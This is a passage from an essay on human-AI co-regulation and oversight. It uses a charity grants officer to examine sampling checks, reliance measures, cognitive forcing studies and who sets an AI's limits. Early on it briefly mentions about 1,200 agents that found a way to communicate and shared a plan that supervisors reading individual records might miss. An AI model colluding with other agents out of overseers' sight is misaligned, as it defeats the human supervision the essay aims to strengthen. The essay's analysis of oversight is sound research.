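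The officer could check a sample instead. Suppose an agent decides 5,000 applications overnight and she reads 300 at random in the morning. If 1% of its decisions share a fault, she has about a 95% chance of reading at least one of them. If only one decision is disastrous, she has a 6% chance of finding it. Sampling can reveal that an agent is generally careless, but it is likely to miss a rare disaster, and it comes too late if the money has already gone.

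Small error rates also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Many of the mistakes may be harmless, or the agent may fix them itself. Still, a person who couldn't improve any single step might help by checking the final result.

Large teams of agents are even harder to supervise, because the problem may be in what they do together. The roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate in July 2026 could have formed more than 700,000 pairs. A supervisor who read a few agents' records might have found each record fairly reasonable and missed the plan the agents shared.

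Gutoreva and colleagues describe safety as stable coordination between partners that work at different speeds and scales. A slow thermostat can control a room that warms up slowly, but no regulator can correct a disturbance that is over before it reacts. If an agent can empty an account in a second, a human supervisor can change what it is allowed to spend next month but can't react in time to stop it. At this speed, a co-regulated system would also need external constraints enforced by software, such as spending limits and automatic stops.

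### Authority over goals

Advocates of co-regulation can answer that they meant people to set goals and norms, not to mark the AI's work. Setting a goal is different from predicting a fact. Suppose the charity's assistant correctly forecasts that one project will teach 200 children to read and another will keep 40 old people out of hospital. The forecast doesn't settle which project the charity should fund. Its trustees have the right to decide because they are responsible for the charity, even if they are bad at forecasting.

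An AI system might predict the decisions of a charity's trustees very well, perhaps better than the trustees themselves could, but they could still make a prediction false by changing their minds. Replacing their vote with the prediction would change who was in charge of the charity, even if every grant stayed the same.

This is the best reason to think that people can keep their authority even when AI is more accurate than they are. It is weaker in practice, because goals need interpreting. If the trustees tell an agent to help the poorest families, the agent has to decide how to measure poverty and what to do about families whose income changes every month. Across 5,000 applications, those decisions may matter more than the instruction. Facts and values are also hard to separate in the work that Baig and colleagues studied. Someone who prefers one safety proposal to another is partly predicting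 whether a technique will work and partly judging which risks deserve attention.

The trustees therefore need a way to find out whether the agent did what they meant. They don't have to be better than the agent at its job to do this. For example, they could notice that it had funded nothing in the poorest district even if they couldn't rank the applications themselves. Shi and colleagues suggest that, as AI gets further ahead of people, it may need to produce evidence, tests or smaller checkable tasks so that people can assess answers they couldn't have produced. If people can't check even those, they will keep their formal authority but have little control.

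Advocates of restraint have a strong reply, which is that setting a goal gives people authority over a system only if the system follows it. Restraints also don't require people to be more accurate than AI. A payment block works even if the assistant understands the charity's finances much better than the officer does.

But someone has to decide where to put the block, when to lift it and what evidence would justify lifting it. These decisions can't be checked against known right answers, and developers increasingly use AI to help make them. If the people who set the limits can no longer tell when the AI's advice about those limits is wrong, the limits may stay in place while the AI effectively decides what they are. The case for co-regulation is strongest for these people. They need to keep enough independent judgment to refuse a recommendation to relax the limits, even when the system making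 it has been right about nearly everything else.

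## How a co-regulated system could be designed and measured

The people who set limits on AI won't keep their independent judgment by accident, so someone has to design for it. In their abstract, Gutoreva and colleagues promise design principles for engineers and governance bodies. The first version of their paper has no section that sets these out, but it does contain design advice in passing. For the grants officer's assistant, the advice comes to this:

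- Where possible, it should show where each claim in a summary comes from.
- It should say how uncertain it is.
- It should let her compare several sources.
- It should prompt her to check when the stakes are high.
- It should have to justify what it recommends.
- It should let her see which parts of an application it has focused on.

These items are sensible, and advocates of restraint could accept all of them because each is a change to the assistant that a developer can make and test. Some are harder than they look. For example, someone has to decide which stakes are high, and the assistant may misjudge them.

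The advice also covers only what the officer sees while she uses the assistant. It doesn't say how often she should work without it, which matters most for keeping her skills. *SCAN*, a framework for learners by two of the three authors, Tsim and Gutoreva, comes closer to addressing this. It sorts tasks into four zones called Substitute, Complement, Aid and Non-negotiable. The officer might put converting files in the first zone and choosing whom to fund in the last. To keep her reading skills, she could also make it non-negotiable to read one evaluation in five herself.

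### What would the system hold steady?

A regulator such as a thermostat needs a variable to control, a target, a sensor and a means of correction. Anyone who says that a person and an AI system regulate each other should be able to name all four, because a list of good features isn't enough to describe a regulator.

| | Heated room | Gutoreva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Temperature | Epistemic agency, with no agreed way to measure it |
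| Target | 20°C | None |
| Sensor | Thermometer | A statistical link between the person's decisions and the AI's |
| Correction | Heater | Prompts, visible sources, demands for justification |

The most obvious gap in the design is that it has no target. The sensor is also a problem, because it measures how closely the human and the AI are coupled rather than the person's ability to judge, which the system is meant to protect.

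*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats alignment as a control problem, where the aim is to control how an AI system changes people's preferences. Its model tracks the world and a person's preferences and beliefs. Both the AI's actions and the way designers and institutions set up the interaction can change these.

One of their rules limits how much the AI may influence a person's preferences. At each step, they measure the distance between the preferences she is expected to have with the AI and those she would be expected to have under some baseline. These distances can total at most a budget *B*, and no single distance may exceed a second limit.

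Suppose the officer rates from 0 to 10 how much measurable results should count. Her rating would have stayed at 5 without the assistant, but with it she gives 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 over four months. The distances from 5 are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. If *B* were 4, the assistant would have gone over budget in the fourth month.

BiCA's budget for the human measures how far she has moved from where she started, so it would count things she learned from a colleague against the assistant. Kanwal and Tran's version counts only the difference the assistant made. This is better in principle but harder to apply, since nobody can observe how an officer would have changed without her assistant. A large funder could estimate the average effect by giving the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its officers.

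Kanwal and Tran don't say which baseline to use or how large the budget should be, and a method for measuring the distances still has to be developed. They acknowledge that preferences and beliefs are hidden, so the system has to infer them from what people say and do.

A charity could build a much cruder system with all four parts today. Suppose it slips ten summaries with a known omission into the officer's work each month, and she normally catches 80% of them. If she catches six or fewer, the assistant asks for her own reading of each evaluation before showing her a summary, until her catch rate recovers.

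But the sensor is noisy. An officer who still catches 80% on average would set off the alarm about one month in eight, and one who had slipped to 60% would fail to set it off in nearly four months out of ten. Planting more omissions would make the test more reliable but take up more of her time. And if she knows the charity plants them, she may read more carefully than she otherwise would.

### Lessons from neurofeedback and health apps

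Gutoreva and colleagues argue that co-regulation is already in use in medicine. Neurofeedback equipment shows people their brain activity as it changes, so that they can learn to control it. A just-in-time health intervention estimates a person's state, often through a phone, and offers support when they seem able to use it. An app might suggest a walk after a long spell of sitting, but not during a meeting.

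Both are real feedback loops, and both have the parts that the position paper leaves vague. Someone chooses a target in advance, such as more walking, and picks a signal that is supposed to track it. In neurofeedback, the person also does most of the regulating. The equipment mainly shows the person their own activity, and it doesn't draft her recommendations or judge which applicant is better. So these examples show that engineers can build a loop around a narrow target, but they are much weaker evidence that an open-ended assistant could keep someone's judgment sound.

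The existence of a loop also doesn't show that it helps. Researchers can test neurofeedback by showing some people a recording of someone else's brain activity instead of their own. If those people improve just as much, the feedback wasn't what helped them.

The same method would work for co-regulation. Half of a group of officers could have an assistant that times its prompts according to each officer's own recent mistakes. The other half would get prompts timed according to another officer's mistakes, so everyone would get the same number of prompts. If the first half did no better than the second, the prompts might still be useful, but the mutual adjustment would have added nothing.

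Another method comes from health apps. Each time the assistant is about to prompt the officer, it could decide at random whether to go ahead. Over a few hundred occasions, this would show how a prompt affects her next decision. Finding out whether she was coming to depend on prompts would require a longer comparison between people.

### Why close agreement is a poor gauge

Gutoreva and colleagues propose using mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's over repeated interaction as the sensor. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you learn about one thing by finding out another. For a yes/no decision where both answers are equally common, it ranges from 0 bits, when knowing the AI's answer doesn't help predict the person's, to 1 bit, when the person's answer can always be predicted from the AI's.

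Suppose the officer and an assistant she has never used judge the same applications. Half of the applications deserve a grant. Each judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds, and their errors are independent. They will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The mutual information is then:

1 + 0.82 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.82) + 0.18 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.18) ≈ 0.32 bits

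The index therefore indicates a fair amount of coupling between two judges who have never had contact. They agree because they both judge the same applications well. If each were right 99% of the time, the index would be 0.86 bits.

One can correct for this by calculating the figure separately for the applications that deserve a grant and those that don't. Within each group, the assistant's answer doesn't help predict the officer's, so the corrected figure is 0, as it should be.

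The corrected index still doesn't measure safety. An officer who copied this assistant every time would score 1 bit on the original index and 0.47 on the corrected one, and so would an officer who always did the opposite of what it said. The corrected index would also be above zero if the officer and the assistant had never interacted but had both read the same misleading report, and it can't show who influenced whom.

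Gutoreva and colleagues mention another possible index, which is how far a person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. It has a similar weakness, because someone who ignores good advice diverges just as much as someone who rejects bad advice. Both indices might help a researcher estimate the AI's influence, but they don't give the officer a number to aim for.

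### Relying too often and relying in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has a better measure. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. It leaves out cases where the two agree, since those don't show whether the person followed the AI or their own judgment. Gutoreva and colleagues took their distinction between delegating too often and delegating in the wrong cases from this paper, but they don't use its measure as their index.

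Suppose the officer and her assistant agree on 60 of 100 applications and are right about all of them. They disagree about the other 40:

- 20 disagreements are about budgets, and the assistant is right in 19 of them.
- 20 are about what a neighbourhood needs, and the officer is right in 12 of them.

The assistant alone would get 60 + 19 + 8 = 87 right, and the officer alone 60 + 1 + 12 = 73. An ideal decision-maker who knew these track records would follow the assistant on budgets and the officer on neighbourhoods, and get 60 + 19 + 12 = 91 right. The most that anyone can gain by combining them is therefore four applications. The table shows what happens if the officer follows the assistant at different rates:

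| Disagreements in which she follows it | Best possible score at that rate | Average score if she picks them at random |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 91 | 80 |
| 30 of 40 | 89 | 83.5 |
| 40 of 40 | 87 | 87 |

Reliance loss is the gap between 91 and the best possible score at her rate. Discrimination loss is the gap between that best possible score and the one she gets. Guo and colleagues divide both by the possible gain, which is 4 here, so they can compare experiments.

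In the first row, she relies on the assistant exactly as often as she should, so her reliance loss is zero. But she follows it in the wrong cases, which loses her 11 applications, and she does much worse than the assistant alone. In the last row, she copies everything, so she makes no choices and her discrimination loss is zero. A low discrimination loss therefore isn't always a sign of good judgment.

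The distinction changes how one reads earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law school admission test, and suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and none of the explanations significantly reduced either kind of loss.

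If the same is true in the grants office, telling the officer to trust her assistant less would do little good, because she needs to know which summaries to doubt. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show people where the AI tends to succeed and fail, rather than only how it reached an answer. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, telling people how accurate the AI was resulted in a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting the words it had relied on.

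Their method requires the person's own answer, given before she sees the AI's, and a record of which answer was right. The charity could easily collect the first but might wait years for the second. The method also can't detect deskilling, which is a more serious drawback for co-regulation. If the officer's own answers became worthless, the ideal decision-maker would ignore them and always follow the assistant. An officer who had forgotten how to judge and copied every answer from the assistant would be doing the same, so she would have no loss of either kind. The charity would still need to test her without the assistant.

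### Do delays and prompts help?

Designers have mostly tried to help people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones by using cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. For example, a program might delay its suggestion or prompt the person for their own answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran one of the best-known tests. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was right 75% of the time. People picked the right ingredient to replace this often:

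| | No AI | AI with simple explanations | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with simple explanations and 48% with forcing. Forcing helped, but it undid less than half of the harm from the wrong advice, and people who had never seen the advice did far better on those questions.

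Forcing also didn't raise the overall score significantly. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that when it was right, people with forcing scored roughly 67%, compared with 72% for people without it. They had become more doubtful of good advice too. A designer would accept this trade if the AI's rare errors were very harmful, but not if all errors were equally harmful.

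Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an earlier study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing may have made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who tire of alerts. An officer who has to click through a warning on all forty of her summaries will probably stop reading the warnings too.

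Explanations have a mixed record as well. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to a 90-page evaluation shows the officer where a claim came from, but she may not have time to read it. She might check the claim if the link took her to the right paragraph. To spot omissions, she would also need a list of what the assistant had found but not used.

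The right approach is less clear for longer tasks, in which the AI first writes a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

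In their abstract, Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise was the most effective at reducing overreliance. But its only statistically significant advantage was over the what-if exercise, and a designer would mainly want to know whether it works better than no exercise.

The study's adjusted analysis reverses two of its raw results. After adjustment, people who did the assumptions exercise had less than half the odds of an accurate review compared with people who did no exercise (odds ratio 0.45), although they were the most accurate group in the raw results. The adjusted analysis also shows people doing better on tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show them doing worse. Both reversals would make sense if the reported odds were for mistakes instead of accurate reviews, in which case the exercise helped a good deal. Until someone clears this up, the study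 is weak evidence for or against the exercise.

Users' opinions aren't enough to show whether a feature helps them. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't produce significantly better reviews. In the meal experiment, people who liked the AI more tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong. A developer who tested these features by asking users what they liked might well remove the ones that protect them.

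The timing of help may matter as much as its form. Time (2026) reported on an experiment by researchers at the Universities of Chicago and Toronto, in which people had to analyse documents and build an argument. Having AI from the start improved their work when they were short of time but made it worse when they had enough time, partly because they remembered less and stuck to the AI's first ideas. A fixed rule such as "think first" would therefore help the officer on a quiet afternoon but could hurt her an hour before a deadline, when she is also most likely to need a second look.

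### A system that stops to ask

In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built something close to a co-regulated system for organizing a series of university seminars. An AI agent keeps track of which speakers have replied, proposes the next step and shows which of the user's written rules it is following. The user approves or edits the plan and the emails. If a speaker requests something the rules don't cover, such as giving the talk by video, the agent stops and asks the user.

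The user's answer then becomes a new rule, so the system gradually needs less help. But this can also make a general rule out of an exception the user meant to allow only once. For example, someone who lets one famous professor speak by video may not want to offer the same to everybody.

Ten people used the system over two days with simulated speakers. Their average rating of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. They also became more comfortable with letting it send most kinds of email without their approval, though that rating rose only from about 3 to 4.3. They remained wary of letting it send emails asking speakers for clarification, which is sensible because the agent has to detect when it lacks information.

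Long and colleagues treat the growing comfort as progress, but they didn't test whether it was justified. One participant reported skimming the other features because the system would flag anything it was unsure about. In a separate test, the component that selects what to flag was right in 93 of 100 scenarios. If some of the seven mistakes were problems it failed to flag, a user who skims everything else could easily miss them. To find out, they would have had to plant errors and count how many people caught.

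*DoubleAgents* works like a thermostat that holds the agent to the user's rules. The dashboard and flags are the sensors, and the user's edits are the correction. It is a good design for keeping an agent under control, but it does only half of what Gutoreva and colleagues want because it doesn't monitor the user.

Its most useful idea for the other half may be rehearsal. Before the agent emails anyone real, users can practise with simulated speakers and go through weeks of correspondence in minutes. A charity could similarly give the officer invented applications whose flaws it already knew, so that she could practise catching mistakes and the charity could measure how well she catches them.

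### Who sets the target, and who can stop the system?

Even with a perfect sensor, someone would still have to decide what the system should aim for. Leaving this to the officer is difficult because she may want different things at different times. In an article on the work of Michael Schrage, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gives the example of a finance chief who wants to question every assumption before an earnings call, but at midnight just wants 17 open decisions off her desk. An agent told to clear the queue would act on what she wants when she is tired.

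Schrage proposes an Agent Charter, which states whose interests the agent represents, what it may decide alone and what it must refer to a person. He also proposes a Reflective Escrow, which holds a decision and the reasons for it until someone has reviewed them. Both proposals are theoretical. They also don't settle which of a user's conflicting preferences the agent should follow, because the charter will reflect what she wants when she writes it. She would probably write a better one on a calm morning than at midnight, and with a colleague to read it.

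Leaving people as they are isn't a neutral target either. Kanwal and Tran point out that a baseline of no intervention works badly when addiction or discrimination has already shaped what someone wants. If the officer had always favoured applicants who write like her, an assistant that perfectly preserved her judgment would also preserve that bias.

The power to stop the system raises a similar difficulty. *Self++*, a design framework for virtual and augmented reality, requires that users be able to override the AI. The officer should clearly be able to override the assistant's actions, but it is less clear whether she should be able to override the checks that protect her own judgment. If she can switch off the checks whenever she likes, she will do it when she is busiest, but if she can't, the charity has taken away some of the independence it wanted to protect. One compromise is to let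 her stop the assistant by herself at any time, but require a second person's agreement to remove a check.

The developer's interests may also differ from hers. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that AI systems optimize for comfort and low effort, which can get in the way of people's growth. A company that earns money from use has a reason to avoid annoying its users with checks. In the extreme case, cognitive colonization, the company's goals become the users' own. In an ordinary product, the same company would choose the target, run the sensor and make the corrections. The charity, or an auditor working for it, should at least run the sensor. Either could plant omissions in summaries and count how many the officer catches, without access to the model.

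These designs also assume that an individual's private judgment is what needs protecting, as when the assistant asks for the officer's answer first. Where a council of elders or an extended family decides together, the assistant might do better to stay silent until they have talked. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that their Western idea of the self could lead to parochial rules, but they don't describe an alternative design. Designers could start by asking each group how it normally catches its own mistakes.

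Even within one charity's office, relying on forcing alone might give the least help to the staff who need it most. In the experiment with the meals, forcing significantly improved complete answers on the questions the AI got wrong only among people who enjoy demanding thought, from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the change from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance. Both groups improved on the simpler part of the task, choosing which ingredient to replace. The forcing designs that failed in the psychiatric study also did worst among people who enjoy demanding thought less.

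Gutoreva and colleagues want protections to reach different users fairly, and worry about people who know little about AI or cannot challenge an algorithm's decision. The charity's applicants could be among them. They may never use the assistant, so they have no part in the mutual adjustment between it and the officer. The officer and the assistant could work together very well and still turn down a project they should have accepted. Applicants would need to see the reasons for a rejection and be able to appeal to someone else, which would constrain both the officer and her assistant from outside.
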